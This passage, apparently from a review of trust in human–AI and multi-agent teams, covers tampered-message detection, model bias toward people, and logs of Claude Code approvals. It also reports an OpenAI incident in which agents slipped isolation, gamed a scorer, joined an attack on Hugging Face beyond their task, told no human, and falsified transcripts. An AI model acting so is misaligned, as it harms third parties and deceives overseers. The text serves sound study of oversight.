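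In simulated teams, this system flagged 77–90% of the messages the researchers had tampered with. GPT-4o, when asked to rate the messages, caught only 50–68%. He et al. conclude that a model's internal signals reveal more than its stated judgements. That may be true, but the comparison favours their method because its classifiers were trained on thousands of examples, while GPT-4o was given only instructions.

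The system also flagged about 7–10% of messages on questions that the team answered correctly. If one message in a hundred were bad, and the system caught 84% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 7% of the rest, about eight of every nine flags would be false. Discarding all flagged messages would therefore lose much useful work. In tests without tampering, the teams' error rates were about 1 to 4 percentage points higher with the system than without it.

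Combining scores over time worked better. The researchers removed an agent from the team if the system had flagged more than 80% of its messages over the last 20 questions. This rule removed every compromised agent and no sound ones. However, the compromised agents were faulty nearly all the time. The rule would miss an agent that is usually reliable but fails on one kind of task, which is a more common problem in ordinary teams.

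Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) found in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that higher trust between agents raised both task success and exposure to risk. Checking messages matters more as agents trust each other more, because an agent that checks less is more exposed to bad inputs.

### How models trust people

In mixed teams, AI agents also have to decide how far to rely on people. Lerman and Dover (2026), in *A closer look at how large language models trust humans*, compared more than 43,000 simulated decisions by language models with decisions by about a thousand people. The decisions included how much to lend to a small business owner, whether to trust a babysitter, how to rate a boss and how much to donate to a charity's founder.

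According to Hebrew University's summary, *The Hidden Logic Behind AI’s Judgments of People* (2026), both people and models favoured those who seemed competent, honest and well-meaning, the same three qualities that Mayer and colleagues identified in 1995. People tended to form a single overall impression, while the models assessed the qualities more separately.

The models' decisions also depended on a person's age, religion and gender, even when everything else about the person was identical. These differences were clearest in decisions about money, where they were sometimes larger and more consistent than people's biases. The models often differed, and a trait that raised one model's trust in a person could lower another's.

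The study can't show whether the models trusted people too much or too little overall, because the people in the scenarios were imaginary and had no record of repaying loans or looking after children. An employer whose AI agents assign work to staff could at least test the agents for bias by changing only the age or gender in a person's description and seeing whether the agents' choices change.

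## Deployed systems and incident reports

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the tasks and often fixed how reliable each partner would be. Records of real use can cover months of work, thousands of agents and losses that no researcher would be allowed to cause. They also show what agents do when nobody has set them up to cooperate. But they usually lack a comparison group, and they seldom show how often each partner was right, so we can see how much a team's members relied on one another but can't tell whether it was too much or too little.

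### Two million agents on a social network

MoltBook is a social network where over two million AI agents post, comment and react to one another without a human script. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used it to test whether collective intelligence appears by itself in a large enough group. They defined collective intelligence strictly, as a group doing better than its best member without anyone assigning roles or rules beforehand.

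The researchers added "probing agents" that looked like ordinary members, posted tasks and left the other members to respond. The hardest tasks were 2,158 questions from HLE, the exam on which the four-model teams described earlier also did poorly. Easier posts set a school maths problem but left out some of the facts, which other probing agents supplied in separate comments. One asked for a basketball player's total score over four years, and the comments gave the number of games per year and the points per game. In the simplest task, counting, a post gave a number and a rule, such as adding two each time, and a reply only had to continue the sequence.

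| Task | Posts | Posts with no reply | Replies | Replies that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 2,158 | 2,123 | 111 | 4 |
| Maths with scattered facts | 103 | 93 | 17 | 11 |
| Counting | 50 | 35 | 17 | 6 |

The discussions answered 0.14% of the exam questions correctly. Working alone, GPT-5.2 got 7.0% right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 15.7%. Nearly all of this gap comes from questions that got no replies, which counted as wrong. On the 35 questions that got replies, the discussions were right three times, GPT-5.2 five times and Sonnet seven times. Those numbers are too small to show much. When the researchers ran GPT-5.2 on the same 35 questions again for a different comparison, it got only three right, the same as the discussions.

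Li and colleagues had a language model grade the replies, and it rated about three-quarters as superficial or irrelevant. They also removed the explicit answers and gave the remaining comments to nine models as background reading. Three models then did better, five did worse and one did the same.

The maths problems help to separate a failure of communication from a failure of ability. Twelve replies tried to solve a problem and eleven were right, so the members that took part could read one another's comments and combine the facts. But few members took part. The probing agents' posts were typical in this respect, since threads across the platform rarely went beyond one round of replies. Popular posts attracted more members but rarely led to longer conversations.

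The study shows that putting many capable agents in one place does not make them work together. It provides less evidence about how well they could work together if they had a reason to try. MoltBook's members had no stake in the answers and no common goal, so they were not a team in the sense used here. People on an ordinary social network might also ignore a stranger who posted two thousand exam questions, but the researchers did not test this.

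### A message board that nobody planned

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through a test of cybersecurity skills. It meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to leave each other messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release.

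OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from the evaluation group METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traces the incident partly to tasks that were impossible to solve in the required way. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. Unlike MoltBook's members, they all had a similar problem, so one agent's discovery could help the rest. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

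The agents soon began to divide the work. One that was running out of budget passed its notes to another with the same task and a much larger budget, and the second agent began to delegate. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. The agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator.

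The agents also developed rules for shared resources, using words such as HOLD and VETO. In one case, a shared file disappeared while the only agent with permission to replace it was silent. A teammate looked at how others had handled a similar lapse, announced a countdown, heard no objection and restored the file. The owner later thanked the teammate. The rules worked less well when another agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then took their silence as consent.

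Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that even a long-running single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached. That would be strong synergy, but their judgement is based on transcripts, and nobody compared the group with one agent given the combined budget of 1,200. The group also looks something like a collective agent, since the goal of getting past the scorer predicts much of what its members did, but nobody has tested this formally.

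### Loyalty to the group

The agents wrote about "the collective" and their "peers", which Soffer and colleagues describe as a shared group identity. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances on the test but might give the others useful information. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to volunteer.

One agent promised to run such an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told the first that it had nothing left to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others, and added, "please honor commit". The first agent wrote that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget, but that fairness favoured going ahead. It appears to have run the experiment.

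The attack on Hugging Face also spread quickly. During the busiest period, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board joined in. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the scope of its task, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

This looks like the conformity researchers have measured in the laboratory, but the evidence is weaker. About 95% of the agents were copies of the same model in much the same situation, and copies often make the same choice without influencing one another. The investigators had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the peak hour, allowing more than one motive per agent. It classified 97 as seeking access to the scorer or information about it, and 21 as seeking to help their peers or the group. An experimenter could isolate the effect of social pressure by giving some agents only the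 group's discoveries and others both the discoveries and the appeals for loyalty.

The group could also restrain its members. One agent asked the others whether it could email a researcher for access to a dataset, and obeyed when another vetoed the idea as social engineering. But no agent is known to have told a human what was happening. A search of the transcripts found three to six agents that considered doing so and none that tried. Some instead posted their concerns on the message board, as if it were the proper authority.

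### Beliefs the group corrected and one it did not

The agents were good at correcting some of one another's mistakes. When the software environments they worked in began to restart without warning, some agents initially blamed a shortage of memory. Others reported restarts with plenty of memory free, and the theory lost support. One agent predicted the next wave of restarts from very little data, and others soon pointed out that the prediction had been wrong.

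The agents did much worse with the belief behind most of their work. After reading a paper about the test, they concluded that the scorer would examine their transcripts for signs of cheating, but OpenAI used no such scorer. The agents had worked out within hours a simple way to cheat that would have earned them full marks. Hundreds of them instead spent days on elaborate schemes to fool the check they expected.

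The agents went wrong because they did not check the belief, not because they lacked ability, though it was hard to check. A restart gave them immediate evidence, but an agent normally stopped running after submitting its work, so it could not report back. Repetition may also have made the belief seem better supported than it was, since the agents who held it relied mainly on the same paper.

The agents also had to decide which messages to trust, because any of them could post under any name. After one accidentally impersonated another and caused confusion, some began to sign their messages with cryptographic keys. At least 19 agents posted keys, and they sent 429 signed messages. Several agents verified the signatures they received, but at least one seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature, and then cited the signature as its authority. An unchecked signature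 gives no more protection than the "safety-aligned" labels that swayed models in the conformity experiments.

Wijk and colleagues had six days on site to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol and spot-checked its work. Copies of that model had taken part in the incident. The model made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately. Agents had also falsified small parts of at least 96 transcripts. The counts of messages and participants are therefore more dependable than the conclusions about why the agents acted as they did.

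### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Records of everyday work show how people's reliance on an AI agent changes with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed logs from Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, the program then asked for permission before each action, but users could choose to approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did it in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

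A release manager can approve fewer of an agent's steps without supervising it less. A manager who approves every step can stop a mistake by refusing permission, so they rarely need to interrupt. One who lets the agent run can watch its progress and step in when something looks wrong. This second manager approves almost nothing but may notice more, especially when each step looks harmless but the overall direction of the work is wrong.

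The change in approval settings could explain the rise in interruptions by itself. Suppose people interrupt in 21% of turns when approval is automatic and in 1% when it is manual, and both kinds of session have the same number of turns. If the share of automatic sessions then rises from 20% to 40%, the overall interruption rate rises from 5% to 9%, although nobody has become more watchful in either kind of session. The real difference between the two kinds of session may be smaller, in which case something else must also have changed. For instance, experienced users might watch more closely or give the agent harder tasks.

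Interruptions are also an imperfect sign of good supervision. Anthropic found that 32% of them supplied missing technical information or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others came from users who had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. The logs don't show how many mistakes users missed.

The experienced users were probably unusual, too. The data covered accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared the following February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. People who disliked or distrusted the agent would have been less likely to use it so much, so some of the apparent growth in trust may come from sceptical users dropping out.

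Data from Anthropic's staff come closer to a test of calibration because they include a measure of success. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. That is the direction expected if trust is well calibrated, but Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded, and the figures do not show whether staff stepped in on the right occasions.

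The agent can help with its own supervision by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. This makes it safer to let the agent run, if it asks at the right moments. Supervision is also easier in software because people can test the product before release. In law or medicine, where checking an answer may take as much skill as producing it, Anthropic expects the move away from step-by-step approval to be slower or take a different form.

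### Approving without reading

Anthropic's later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. As in the earlier example of Ana and Ben, this rate doesn't show whether users approved the right requests.

The company paid 1,053 testers to do programming work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command that had no real effect if approved. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

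Because this was a controlled experiment, the testers had less to lose than people working on their own code and may have been less careful. Still, the steep decline within a session suggests that requests for approval lose much of their value when there are too many.

A check that misses most errors is also worth much less under the threshold rule. If it finds only a fraction $d$ of them, checking pays when

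$$p < 1 - \frac{c}{dL}$$

where $p$, $c$ and $L$ are the partner's accuracy, the cost of a check and the loss from an error, as before. When an error costs 20 times as much as a check, the threshold falls from 95% for a perfect check to about 63% for one with $d = 0.136$. A manager who approves requests at that level of attention might do better to stop reading most of them and study a few important ones properly. Users already seem to make some distinction of this kind, since they rejected 39% of the agent's *plans* but only 3% of its requests to carry out single actions.

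Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own settings, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The company also has a commercial interest in agents that can run longer without a person. In its post, Anthropic does not report how often the automatic check blocked safe commands in the experiment, which matters because false alarms encourage disuse.

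In August 2026 Anthropic made the automatic check the default on most of its plans. Approval rates in later logs will be a poorer measure of trust, because many users will have kept the default.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which Lee and See used as an example of misuse, shows how a whole crew can rely on one faulty source while believing it has several. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives a detailed account in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). The ship left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. About an hour later, its satellite navigation receiver lost its signal because an antenna cable had come loose.

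The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading. The estimate did not account for wind and current, which slowly pushed the ship off course. The following evening, the ship ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue totaled about $7 million. The NTSB says the error went unnoticed for more than 34 hours, rather than the 24 that Lee and See give.

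The crew did have checks, but most of them depended on the same receiver:

- The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, using coordinates from the receiver.
- An electronic map showed the ship on its planned route, again using the receiver's position.
- An alarm was meant to sound if the receiver's position differed too much from the autopilot's own estimate. After the fault, both used the same speed and heading data, so they agreed.
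- The captain asked the officers whether they had seen two marker buoys. One officer had seen an object on the radar where the navigation system led him to expect a buoy, and assumed that it was the right one. The next officer never saw the second buoy but reported that he had, partly because the receiver showed the ship on course.

These added almost no information beyond what the faulty receiver provided, like AI agents that repeat a claim from the same document, but to the captain they looked like several sources in agreement. The ship also carried a separate radio navigation system, which showed the correct position when the ship ran aground. Regularly comparing the two systems would have exposed the error, but the investigators concluded that the crew had not deliberately done so.

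The lookouts provided independent evidence. They reported red lights where there should have been none, and later blue and white water straight ahead. The officer on duty acknowledged these reports but did nothing. The team had the information it needed but gave the machine too much weight relative to the lookouts.

The NTSB listed poor training and design among the probable causes, along with the officers' over-reliance on automation. When the receiver lost its signal, it chirped for one second and displayed two small abbreviations in a room behind the main controls. A louder alarm was available, but the installer had not connected it. The cruise line had also failed to train its officers properly in the limits of the equipment.

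Their trust had a reasonable basis, since the receiver had worked well for three and a half years. It may have matched the receiver's average reliability. But it lacked temporal specificity, because it didn't change when the receiver failed.

Accident reports are a biased sample, because nobody investigates the voyages on which a crew relied on its receiver and arrived safely. This report alone therefore can't show how often such reliance is a mistake. But a check would have taken so little time that the rate hardly matters in this case. Suppose that comparing the two systems takes a minute and that an officer's time costs $100 an hour. Comparing them every hour, day and night, for three and a half years would have cost about $51,000, less than 1% of the loss from this accident.
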